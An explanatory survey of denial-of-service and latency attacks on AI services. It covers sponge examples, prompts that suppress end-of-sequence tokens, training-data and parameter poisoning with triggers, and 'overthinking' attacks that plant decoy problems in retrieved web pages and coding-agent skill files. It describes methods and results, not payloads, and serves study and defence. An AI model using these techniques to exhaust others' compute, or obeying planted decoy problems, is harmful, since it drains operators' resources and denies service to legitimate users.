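# Denial-of-service attacks on AI systems and the cost of losing access to AI models

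## How an AI service runs out of capacity

A denial-of-service attack is a deliberate attempt to stop a computer system from serving its legitimate users. The familiar form is a flood of traffic, which is called a distributed attack, or DDoS, when it comes from many machines at once. AI systems face floods like any other online service. They also face a kind of attack that matters much less for an ordinary website, because how much computing a model does depends heavily on what a request contains. A chatbot may write ten words in reply to one question and ten thousand in reply to another of the same length, and the person asking has some influence over how long the reply is.

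Security researchers distinguish three properties of a system that an attacker can damage. Integrity means that its answers are correct, confidentiality that its private information stays private, and availability that its legitimate users get answers in time. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) take this distinction from the US standards body NIST in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. Most research on attacking neural networks has dealt with integrity, for instance with pictures altered so that a model mislabels them. Availability can fail while every answer stays correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice. A late answer can be as bad as a wrong one, and Gu and colleagues call an assistant that needs thirty seconds to begin its reply unusable.

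### Floods and expensive requests

A classical flood works by volume. The attacker sends more data than the target's connection can carry, or opens so many connections that the server has no room to track new ones. Other floods work at the application level, requesting web pages or calling a service's programming interface faster than the servers can respond. Defenders routinely filter the traffic, cap the number of requests from each source and keep spare capacity. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from such attacks, stopped more than 8,200 of them an hour in the third quarter of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026), 90.6% of the network-level attacks that Cloudflare handled in the first half of the year ended in under ten minutes. Both figures count attacks that Cloudflare blocked, so they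 don't measure how often floods succeed.

A latency attack is an input, or an act of tampering, that makes a model do far more work than usual and so answer late or use more energy. The attacker exploits the limited supply of computation by making each request take more work, so one well-formed request of ordinary size may be enough. Filters that check only the number and size of requests will let it through. Gu and colleagues find the most similar earlier attacks in those on ordinary algorithms, such as entries chosen so that they all collide in the same slot of a lookup table, or a text that a pattern-matching rule takes extremely long to process.

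The definition requires a hostile input to use a disproportionate amount of computation. A huge document or a hard mathematical problem also takes a lot of computation, but because of its visible size or real difficulty. Gu and colleagues therefore compare a hostile input with ordinary ones of the same outward size and settings. This distinction is clear on paper but harder for a server to make, because a long, legitimate reasoning problem can use the same resources as a malicious one.

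### The path of one request

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, most of them graphics processors (GPUs). A large service keeps several copies of a model running. In *Simulate Before You Scale*, a team at IBM that built a simulator of such services describes the stages a request passes through (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026).

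An admission step accepts or rejects the request. A router then sends an accepted request to one of the model's copies, where it waits in a queue. When its turn comes, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. This stage requires a lot of arithmetic, and a single long prompt can fully occupy an accelerator (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026). The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model.

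A model keeps writing until it produces the end-of-sequence token, the special token that ends an answer, or reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the operator allows for one request. Nobody can be sure beforehand which will happen first, or when. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) therefore concludes that the number of arriving requests is a poor guide to load, since the computation a request needs depends on how many tokens it ends up consuming. Models that reason before they reply make this harder to predict because they also write reasoning tokens. The service often hides these from the user, but the accelerator still has to compute every one.

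All this time the request also takes up memory. For each token of the prompt and of the answer so far, the model stores intermediate results that it will need when it writes the next token. This store is the key-value cache, and it saves the model from recomputing the whole text at every step. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size in bytes as:

M = 2 × L × ℓ × d × (h_kv ÷ h) × b

L is the number of layers in the model, ℓ the number of tokens, d the width of the model's internal representation and b the number of bytes per stored number. The fraction is the share of the model's attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier text) for which it keeps separate entries. The 2 is there because each entry consists of a key and a value. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, L is 32, d is 4,096, the fraction is 8/32 and b is 2. That comes to 128 kilobytes per token, or about 4 gigabytes for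 a request of 32,000 tokens, as much memory as 32 requests of 1,000 tokens each.

The formula is linear in length, but the load on the server grows faster because a longer answer also occupies memory for longer. If the prompt is short and every token takes equally long to write, an answer ten times the usual length reaches about ten times the memory and takes ten times as long, so its memory use added up over time is roughly a hundred times as large.

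### Why users share accelerators

Generating a single token takes little arithmetic. Most of the time goes to fetching the model's parameters and the request's cache from memory, which leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Servers use these units by running tokens from many users through the model in the same pass. Requests join and leave this batch continually, so none has to wait for the whole batch to finish.

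Memory limits how many users a GPU can serve at once. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, 512 simultaneous requests of 1,024 tokens need about 133 gigabytes of cache, far more than a single GPU holds. Providers also have a commercial reason to share chips between models, because a chip reserved for one model can sit unused nearly all the time. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses a three-week record of 89 models in production at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the median active model was idle in 96% of the observed hours.

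Because requests share a server, one user's request can slow down another's. Every request in a batch waits for the slowest operation in the pass, so a long prompt delays users who are partway through receiving their answers. A full cache is worse because the server has to interrupt some running requests and discard their stored tokens. It must later recompute or reload those tokens, which adds load when the server has no spare capacity. Guhathakurta and colleagues describe how one large request can set off a cascade of these interruptions when it reaches a nearly full copy of a model. The interruptions don't occur below the memory limit, so a service can look healthy until shortly before it can no longer keep up with requests.

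### Why new capacity arrives late

Cloud services respond to overload by automatically starting more copies of the model, but overload can develop before a new copy is ready. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache of one copy can grow 3.2-fold within ten seconds, whereas starting another copy takes up to several minutes. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports measured start-up times of around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. During start-up, the system has to launch its processes, move the parameters from disk into the accelerator's memory and prepare the chip for serving. A model that is already running returns the first word of its response to a 1,000-token request in under a second.

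Operators therefore keep some capacity idle. Yang and colleagues mention a production system that by default aims to use only 60% of its GPUs' capacity. It is difficult to say how much reserve would be enough. In one public record of chatbot traffic that they cite, the week's peak was 4.1 times its average. *TokenScale* (2025) modelled services with up to four times the throughput needed for average demand, and concluded that spare capacity by itself did not absorb the bursts. In its test on a real model, a burst pushed the wait for the first token past its target almost immediately.

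Start-up times are coming down. Yuan and colleagues cut them by a factor of up to 7.2 by overlapping steps that servers normally run in sequence, and *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* relies on idle, partly loaded copies that can be ready within seconds. Both methods assume that an accelerator is free. If none is, the provider must rent or build more capacity in a tight market. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes data-centre projects that take years, and cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. During an overload, a provider with no spare chips can do little except make users wait or turn some of them away.

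### The amplification factor

Researchers express the strength of a latency attack as an amplification factor, the cost of an attacked request divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary one. Gu and colleagues define it as:

AF = M(attacked request) ÷ median of M over the matched ordinary requests

M can be any measure of the resources a request uses, such as tokens written, seconds elapsed or energy used. If ordinary answers have a median length of 200 tokens and the attacked answer runs to 4,000, the factor for tokens is 20. The ordinary requests must go to the same model with the same settings, on the same hardware and under the same load, and the experimenter must choose them without looking at the quantity the attack tries to increase. Comparing a 4,000-token attacked answer only with ordinary answers of 4,000 tokens would give a factor of 1 and hide the attack's effect. For an attack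 that starts from an existing prompt, the natural comparison is the clean version of that prompt.

An attack that multiplies tokens by 20 does not necessarily multiply delay or energy by 20. Delay also depends on how fast the chip moves data and on what other requests are in the batch. Even two factors for delay may not be comparable, because each is relative to the delay on ordinary inputs. DeepSloth, one of the attacks that Gu and colleagues review in their survey, targets networks that handle easy inputs on a small device and pass hard ones to a remote server. Forcing every input to the server raised the delay to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image collections. The factor was about 22 for one collection and 1.5 for the other, because ordinary inputs from the two collections finish early at different rates. The survey also gives an energy example in which several models faced the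 same attack. The model with the smallest factor, 1.09, had the largest absolute increase in energy because it used the most to begin with. For these reasons, Gu and colleagues leave each study's figures in their original units.

Nor does a large factor by itself bring a service down. Suppose a request normally takes time T from start to finish, the attacked stage accounts for a share f of that time, and the attack multiplies the cost of the stage by A. The whole request then takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long as before. It misses a deadline D only if

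A > 1 + (D ÷ T − 1) ÷ f

Suppose a service usually answers in two seconds and its users give up after ten. If the attacked stage makes up 80% of the normal time, users will give up once the attack slows that stage by a factor of more than 6. If the stage makes up 10%, the factor must exceed 41. This calculation assumes that the request runs alone on the machine and that its stages run one after another, so it will tend to understate the danger on a busy shared server, where queues form.

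Studies that report an attack's amplification factor should also report the resources the attacker used. Gu and colleagues propose separating the one-time expense of finding a harmful input from the expense of each delivery, and including failed attempts. For the victim, they would count only the additional consumption. They would convert both sides to a common unit, such as money, before calculating a ratio. Few studies account for the attacker's resources, though DeepSloth reports about 2 milliseconds of attacker computation per input. This omission matters for commercial language models because many charge by the token. An attacker using a paid account is billed for the long answer he provokes, while one who hides the text in a document that other people's systems will read pays almost nothing. The attacker's expense is a weaker guide to risk when safety is at stake, because someone who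 wants to delay a particular vehicle may be willing to spend a great deal.

### Four routes to an unavailable service

Flooding a service with traffic is the oldest way to exhaust its capacity. The flood can block the network connection or the login page before any model is involved, or it can consist of more ordinary prompts than the accelerators can process.

An attacker can also use up capacity by making each request take more work, as in the latency attacks described above. The harmful content can come from the user's prompt, a web page that the model retrieves, poisoned training data or altered model parameters, and the effect on the accelerator is much the same. Attackers can also exploit agents, which are language models that act in steps by calling tools and reading the results, because one instruction may set off a long series of model calls. A service can defend against these attacks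 with a work budget, a hard limit on how much work may enter a compute-intensive stage.

A system can also become unusable while its servers have spare capacity. Many AI products have safeguards that block a request or halt a task when something looks dangerous, and an attacker who learns what triggers them can trigger them on purpose. Gu and colleagues give the example of verification software that withholds an answer whenever it cannot certify that the answer is robust. An attacker can deny service by repeatedly provoking that response. The amplification factor doesn't apply to such an attack, so a better measure is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses.

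The last way a service can run out of capacity is by losing something it shares with other services, such as a cloud provider or a network link. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault disables several services that people had assumed would fail independently. Two unrelated services that are each down 1% of the time will both be down about 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If all of their downtime comes from one shared component, they will both be down 1% of the time, or more than three and a half days a year. A customer who plans to switch from one to the other then has a fallback (whatever a system or its users do when the model does not answer in time) that fails at the same time as the service it was meant to replace.

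None of these outcomes requires an attacker. A popular product launch can overload a service as a flood of malicious requests would, and a badly written program can trap an agent in a loop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, attribute disruptions at the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to heavy demand and an underestimate of how much computation its reasoning would need. This explanation is plausible but poorly documented, since their only source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

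Providers also restrict access deliberately to ration capacity. In November 2026, the research firm Futurum found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude. The analyst Nick Patience, who reported the result, gives 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These figures include both brief slowdowns and outright refusals, and some of those customers could presumably have bought a larger allowance. A company that reaches a cap during the working day still needs a fallback, just as it would if its provider were under attack.

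## Inputs that make a model write far more than it should

An attacker who can lengthen a language model's answer can make a small request use a lot of computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. They had noticed that a neural network can use very different amounts of energy and time on two inputs of the same size, and they searched for inputs at the high end of that range. They called them sponge examples because the inputs soak up energy.

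### How sponge examples work

Some sponge examples increase the number of tokens a model has to process. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed dictionary. A common word is usually a single token, while an unfamiliar one breaks into several. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a rare 16-letter word becomes four tokens, and the same word with one typing error becomes seven. If the odd text also leads the model to write a longer answer, the amount of computation grows faster still, because each new token depends on all the tokens read and written before it.

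Other inputs reduce the number of zeros inside the network. Many networks, especially those that process images, include a step that replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so some specialised chips save energy by skipping those multiplications. An input that leaves fewer zeros reduces this saving, even though the network performs the same steps.

The first mechanism was far more powerful. With inputs of only 15 characters, three of the four translation models that Shumailov and colleagues tested used 26 to 31 times as much energy on a GPU as on ordinary text, and took 23 to 26 times as long. Later papers often repeat a "30-fold" figure that comes from these results. The fourth translation model used only 4.3 times as much energy, and on two of the three language-understanding tasks, energy use never rose to much more than double. Random strings of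 characters also raised the translation models' energy use, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, so an attacker could do some damage without searching for effective inputs.

The team also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing anything about how it worked. They paid for the service, sent 50-character texts one at a time and timed each response. The response time rose from 1 millisecond for ordinary text to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Azure still reported high confidence in these translations, so its confidence score would not have revealed the problem. The team informed Microsoft before publishing.

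That is a 6,000-fold slowdown, but from a starting value of only about a millisecond. If ordinary translations had taken a tenth of a second, the same 6-second delay would have been a 60-fold slowdown, closer to what the team measured on its own machines. The researchers also suspected that Azure was reusing stored results, which makes its response times harder to interpret.

### The small effect on image classifiers

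An image classifier does not write an answer of variable length, and it usually scales every picture to the same size and puts it through the same steps. This leaves an attacker one way to raise its energy use, which is to reduce the number of zeros in its calculations, since some chips save energy by skipping them. Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use by 1% to 3% over ordinary photographs. They measured this on a simulated chip that skips zeros because the difference was too small to measure reliably on a GPU.

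Later researchers disagreed about whether even this effect was real. According to Gu and colleagues, the study that introduced SkipSponge, an attack on a model's stored parameters, found at most about 3% extra energy use on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. But Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, rebuilt both original search methods and tested them on seven classifiers. The share of non-zero values was on average within 0.04 of what Shumailov and colleagues had reported.

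These findings conflict less than they seem to. Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero values rather than energy, so they confirmed the mechanism but not its effect on energy use. The 3% ceiling is about what the original paper had claimed for images. Nobody has shown that a hostile picture of normal size has a large effect on ordinary image classifiers, and the failed reproduction is not evidence against the much larger results for translation.

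Müller and Quiring also explained why the attack works. The images that required the most computation tended to have large, flat areas of one colour. A network detects patterns such as edges, and where there are none, its internal values cluster near zero. A later rescaling step often shifts this cluster slightly above zero, so fewer values are negative and get set to zero. On ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, nearly uniform images raised the share of non-zero values from 0.59 to 0.71, slightly more than the original search methods achieved with much more computation.

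The chip limits how much extra energy such an attack can use. In the simulation by Shumailov and colleagues, skipping zeros saved between 13% and 29% of the energy on ordinary photographs, depending on the classifier. An input that eliminated every zero would therefore raise energy use by 15% to 41%. For a language model, the limit is the longest answer the operator permits, which may be dozens of times the usual length.

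### Delaying the end of an answer

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including the end-of-sequence token. An attacker can lengthen the answer by making that one token less likely. If its probability were the same at every step, p, and the operator's output limit were B tokens, the average length would be:

average length = (1 − (1 − p)^B) ÷ p

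If p, the probability of stopping at each step, is 1 in 200 and the limit is 4,000 tokens, the average answer is 200 tokens long. At 1 in 400, the average is 400 tokens. At 1 in 20,000, it would be 20,000 tokens without the limit, but 82% of answers reach the limit, so the average is about 3,600. In a real model the probability varies from step to step, typically rising as an answer nears completion. For this case, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chatter Attack* that an upper bound on the probability of stopping at every step guarantees a corresponding minimum expected length.

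Several attacks apply this idea to different kinds of model. NMTSloth makes small changes to a translation model's input that make the translation needlessly long. Verbose images do the same to models that answer questions about pictures, and a filter that reads only the user's text will miss the attack because the harmful content is in the picture. Engorgio targets chatbots and similar models, using the model's parameters to find prompts that make the end-of-sequence token less likely. AutoDoS builds prompts automatically without access to the parameters, so it is more relevant to commercial services that keep their models private.

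Miao and colleagues argue that attacks such as Engorgio are hard to optimise because models choose their words partly at random. The attacker tries to stop the model from ending its answer at thousands of future steps, but one unexpected word can change the rest of the answer. Chatter Attack instead targets the opening of the answer. It adds a short prefix to the user's question that makes the model begin by expressing doubt, and it tries to keep the later text tied to that opening. The method was designed for models that reason before they reply, and Miao and colleagues say it is less effective on conversational models that do not.

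They tested it on three open models with questions from three math collections, and ran Engorgio on the same questions for comparison. Each factor below is the average length of the attacked answers divided by that of ordinary ones.

| Model | Questions | Ordinary answer (tokens) | Engorgio | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | GSM8K | 424 | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| R1-7b | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
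| R1-7b | MathQA | 411 | 1.9 | 18.1 |
| QwQ-32b | GSM8K | 991 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| QwQ-32b | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| QwQ-32b | MathQA | 3,956 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 390 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MathQA | 113 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 31.5 comes from one model on one set of fairly easy questions. On QwQ-32b, whose ordinary answers are already long, the same attack less than doubled their length on two of the three question sets. But it added nearly 3,000 tokens to QwQ-32b's average MathQA answer, compared with about 800 for gpt-oss-20b, even though gpt-oss-20b's answers grew by a factor almost five times as large. The Engorgio results also call for some caution because they come from researchers presenting a competing attack.

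An attack that works on one model may fail on another. An earlier method by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, which pushes a model into repeating itself, made R1-7b's answers to the GSM8K questions 2.7 times as long on average, but it made QwQ-32b's answers shorter than usual in all three collections of questions. An attacker would therefore need to know, or be able to test, which model a service runs.

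An operator could also notice these attacks from the drop in accuracy. Under Chatter Attack, the share of MATH-500 questions that R1-7b answered correctly fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many answers reached the limit before the model had given a result. To stay unnoticed, an attacker would need a method that lets the model finish. The most effective instruction to be brief reduced the average length of attacked answers to GSM8K questions from 13,300 tokens to about 5,100, still 12 times the ordinary length. PD3F, a defence built specifically against this type of attack, reduced it to about 6,700.

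### Attackers who can only send prompts

Access to a model's parameters makes the search easier, but someone attacking a commercial chatbot can normally only send text and read the reply. Miao and colleagues built a version of their attack for this setting that reached a factor of 18.5. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing such attacks under the same conditions. In it, the attacker knows how the model splits text into tokens but cannot see its parameters or probabilities.

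One of their two attacks, EOGen, searches for prompts of three to seven English-like words. It repeatedly tests a small group of prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers and recombines them. The results vary a lot between models. On Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, 52% of the answers to EOGen's prompts were longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once. Ordinary instructions had this effect in 4% of trials.

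By contrast, EOGen did no better than random words on the DeepSeek-Coder model. The model's answers to EOGen's prompts exceeded the context window in 13% of trials, compared with 16% for short random prompts, and the average lengths were almost identical. Manu and colleagues' own table shows a clear improvement only on Phi-3, although they write that EOGen outperformed every comparison on all three models it attacked.

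Their second attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network to write the harmful prefix, rewarding it when the target model produces a long answer. It was more effective than the first. Phi-3's average output rose from 2,687 to 11,061 tokens, and its average response time rose from 49 to 220 seconds. They trained the attack against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, so the result on Phi-3 shows that such prefixes can work on models other than the one used to find them.

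Manu and colleagues measure severity as the number of tokens written divided by the size of the context window. This ratio shows how extreme an answer is, but it can make a model look safer than it is. Under RL-GOAL, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 2.04 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version scored only 0.50, and they call the larger model comparatively robust. Yet both models wrote about 5.6 times as much as they did without the attack, when the smaller model averaged 1,477 tokens and the chat model 369. An operator who had planned capacity around the chat model's short answers would face the same proportional increase as one running the smaller model.

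The benchmark covers only small open models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters and context windows under 32,000 tokens. Manu and colleagues note that its results may not apply to the large models behind commercial services, where the provider can also filter prompts or slow down a suspicious account.

### Plain requests

An attacker may not need a specially constructed prompt. In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models in ordinary language to carry out impractical and pointless tasks. They started with examples written by people, used a group of language models to generate more, and tested the collection on many open and proprietary models. The requests consistently produced excessive output. Combining them with jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) strengthened the effect.

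Other experiments are consistent with this finding. In the benchmark by Manu and colleagues, a prompt that openly asked the model never to stop pushed Phi-3 past its context window in 33% of trials. EOGen had a higher success rate, but the open request required no search. In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, a simple heuristic prompt produced longer answers than Engorgio in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set.

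Plain requests are harder to filter out. Prompts produced by automated search often read like nonsense, so a service can look for unnatural text. Such a filter would miss a fluent request for an enormous table, and some customers really do want enormous tables. Servers already have difficulty telling a latency attack from a large but legitimate job, and here the difference depends almost entirely on the user's intention. Chen and colleagues report that existing defences have significant limitations against requests of this type. A provider that offers free access or a flat subscription also has to pay for these requests itself.

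### Models altered in advance

An attacker who can influence a model's training can train it to write far more than it should. In denial-of-service poisoning, the attacker does this during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The attacker slips examples into the training data that change when the model stops writing. The change can depend on a trigger, so that the model behaves normally until someone sends an input that contains the trigger.

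An attacker can also flip individual bits in a language model's stored parameters, as BitHydra does, to make the model less likely to produce the end-of-sequence token. This requires tampering with the memory or files that hold the model, which is much harder than sending a prompt. After the bits are flipped, the attacker does not need to send anything more.

Researchers have also tampered with training to reduce the number of zeros in a network. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few of the training updates can make a model use more energy on every input it later receives. This could happen when a company pays an outside firm to train its model, or when many participants train one jointly. Gu and colleagues report that controlling 5% to 15% of the updates increased energy use to as much as about 1.57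 times the original in a simulated chip, while accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original.

This is much more than sponge examples achieved on image classifiers, because the attacker can shape the network instead of looking for a picture that exploits it. Cinà and colleagues also found that repairing a poisoned model may cost more than most users can afford. SkipSponge is weaker but requires less access. It adjusts a finished model using less than 1% of the training data and raises energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, depending on the model and the task.

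Filters on incoming text do little against a tampered model. In sponge poisoning, ordinary requests from honest users use too much compute, so a filter has nothing to detect. If the model responds to a trigger, the filter would have to recognise a phrase that only the attacker knows, and testing the model with normal inputs would show nothing unusual.

The amplification factor can miss tampering too. If poisoning has made all requests to a model use the same amount of energy, the factor is 1. To detect the tampering, an operator would have to compare the model with a clean copy or with records from before the change. Someone who downloads a poisoned model and has never run the original may assume its energy use is normal.

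### How the output limit shapes the damage

An output limit caps the length of an answer, whether a strange prompt, a plain request or a tampered model made it long. It therefore also caps how much any of these attacks can lengthen an answer. If a service's ordinary answers are 200 tokens long and its limit is 4,000, no attack can make a single answer more than 20 times the ordinary length. If the operator raised the limit to 16,000, the same attack might reach 80 times.

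The effect on the whole service also depends on how many requests reach the limit. If a share s of them do so and the rest keep their usual length, average output rises by:

increase = s × (limit ÷ ordinary length − 1)

With a limit of 4,000 and 1% of requests reaching it, the average answer grows from 200 to 238 tokens, an increase of 19%. With 5% it grows to 390 tokens, an increase of 95%. Other limits give very different results for the same share of hostile requests:

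| Output limit (tokens) | Largest possible factor | Increase if 1% reach the limit | Increase if 5% reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 4% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 19% | 95% |
| 16,000 | 80 | 79% | 395% |

When prompts are short, an answer's memory use, multiplied by the time the memory is held, grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so an answer of 4,000 tokens uses about 400 times as much as one of 200. If 1% of requests reach a 4,000-token limit and the rest stay at 200, the total by this measure is roughly five times the normal level, although the service writes only 19% more text.

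Published factors likewise depend on the operator's limit as much as on the attack. Manu and colleagues stopped every answer under RL-GOAL at 16,384 tokens, and 46% of Phi-3's answers reached that limit without ending. Those answers account for about two-thirds of the tokens Phi-3 wrote under the attack. The average answer was 11,061 tokens long. With a limit of 4,096, the average could not have exceeded 4,096, and a limit above 16,384 would probably have raised it. Two studies with different limits therefore can't be compared by their factors alone.

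Shumailov and colleagues had already proposed a limit of this kind in their original paper. They suggested measuring the time or energy ordinary inputs need, setting a threshold above that level, and returning an error when a request exceeds the threshold. A low threshold gives more protection but also cuts off honest users who need a long answer, such as a programmer asking for a complete file of code.

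Miao and colleagues tested an output limit on a small simulated service. Without an attack, the server handled an average of 2.2 requests at a time. Chatter Attack raised this to 17.4, and the limit brought it down to 6.2. That was still nearly three times the usual number, because the model could keep writing in response to each hostile request until it reached the limit.

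## Reasoning models made to think too long

The amount of work a reasoning model does before it answers varies widely, even among honest requests. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on ten models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 791 tokens for short factual questions and 18,136 for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, though both kinds of question fit in a few lines. An attacker can therefore get more than twenty times the work of a simple question by sending a hard problem, without having to delay the end-of-sequence token.

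The people affected may not notice the extra reasoning. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning from end users, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost. Someone using a chatbot on a free or flat-rate plan pays the same for either answer. The company that runs the application pays its model provider for every reasoning token, but it may also be unable to read the reasoning.

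### Problems planted in public content

Many applications look up web pages or documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. In OverThink, the attacker edits one of those pages to include an unrelated problem, without ever contacting the service. The planted text gives the model a pretext for solving the problem and keeps the solution almost entirely out of the reply. The model does the extra work but still answers the user's question correctly, so the user sees nothing wrong with the answer.

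Reasoning models can use more tokens on a problem that people find easier than on a harder one. Kumar and colleagues tested several kinds of problem on three models, which wrote an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens for a Sudoku and 8,923 for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suspect that models reason longest when a task has many small steps they can check, because they try again after each failed check. For their main experiments, the researchers chose a type of step-by-step calculation that also has many such steps, and used a language model to generate variants that took even longer.

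They planted a general-purpose version of the problem in texts from three collections and tested nine models. FreshQA asks about facts that may change, SQuAD asks about short passages from Wikipedia, and MuSR consists of long invented stories that require several steps of inference. The largest proportional increase was for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD. The table gives o1's results on all three collections:

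| Questions | Ordinary reasoning tokens | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |

The attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens in every row. The factor reaches 46 on SQuAD because o1 hardly needs to reason about those questions. An application that handles simple lookups would therefore see the largest proportional rise in its bill. One that already does difficult work would pay about the same extra amount per question but might not notice it. On SQuAD, the factors for the other eight models ranged from 13 for Mistral's reasoning model to 39 for Gemini 2.5. Some models were more susceptible than o1 on the MuSR stories. On the murder mysteries, the factor was 11 for Grok, 10 for o4-mini and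 6 for o1. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the MuSR stories at most doubled.

The answers mostly stayed correct. On FreshQA, o1 was right 95% of the time under attack and 91% without it. Most of the exceptions were in MuSR, where Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

An attacker who knows which page people will consult can also write the problem to fit the page's subject. In a smaller test on FreshQA, an optimised problem of this kind made GPT-5 use 27.7 times as many reasoning tokens, about 15,500, while its accuracy stayed the same. Such a problem takes more effort to prepare, so it makes most sense for a page that many applications retrieve.

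Kumar and colleagues counted tokens but did not measure how long users waited or whether any service failed, so their results are stronger evidence of higher costs than of lost availability.

### Results on newer models

The paper first appeared in February 2025, and Kumar and colleagues have since added newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 from June 2026. They conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude 3.7 generated 1,710 reasoning tokens per question and Fable 5 generated 3,900, or 2.3 times as many. At the price they give for Fable 5, $50 per million tokens, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents.

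This comparison is weaker than it looks because both numbers come from attacked requests. The paper gives no count for Fable 5 on ordinary requests, and the model may reason longer about everything. Counts for both ordinary and attacked requests are available for two OpenAI models. From o3-mini to GPT-5, the ratio of attacked to ordinary counts rose from 4 to 6 on FreshQA but fell from 35 to 20 on SQuAD.

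The team also planted problems in files that coding agents read. Those in skill files, which hold instructions for particular tasks, had the largest effect. They multiplied the amount of reasoning by 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, 2.8 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The paper's abstract gives 17 as the maximum for coding agents, but its results and conclusion give 12.7. All the resulting programs passed their tests, so a developer checking only the finished code would have found nothing wrong. Adding irrelevant details to pictures had a smaller effect, multiplying reasoning by 1.5 in Sonnet 5 and 2.7 in Kimi K2.6.

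### Prompts sent straight to the model

Other researchers assume that the attacker is a user of the service. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker can only send text and measure the length of the reply. Their program repeatedly adjusts a 20-token prompt and keeps the changes that lengthen the answer. In June 2025 they tried it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small non-reasoning model Llama 3.2, and capped every answer at 4,096 tokens. On four of them, the search used only 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose answer reached this limit. That many tokens cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents for Gemini.

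ThinkTrap generally produced longer answers than the four methods in the comparison, which included sponge examples and plain requests for long explanations. But all four were also ways of provoking long answers, so the results do not provide an amplification factor. An output of 4,096 tokens is also not unusual for a reasoning model, since DeepSeek-R1 writes more than four times that on an average AIME problem. ThinkTrap's prompts for one small DeepSeek model still worked on others trained on the same reasoning examples, but most unrelated models answered them in fewer than 800 tokens.

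ReasoningBomb moves the search for prompts to the attacker's own computer. Testing each prompt by running it gets slower as the prompts improve, and Liu and colleagues saw the time per test rise from 23 to 191 seconds. They therefore trained a small predictor that uses an open model's internal state, just after it has read a prompt, to estimate how long the model will reason. A second model learns to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that get high estimates. The attacker then needs only an ordinary subscription to the target service.

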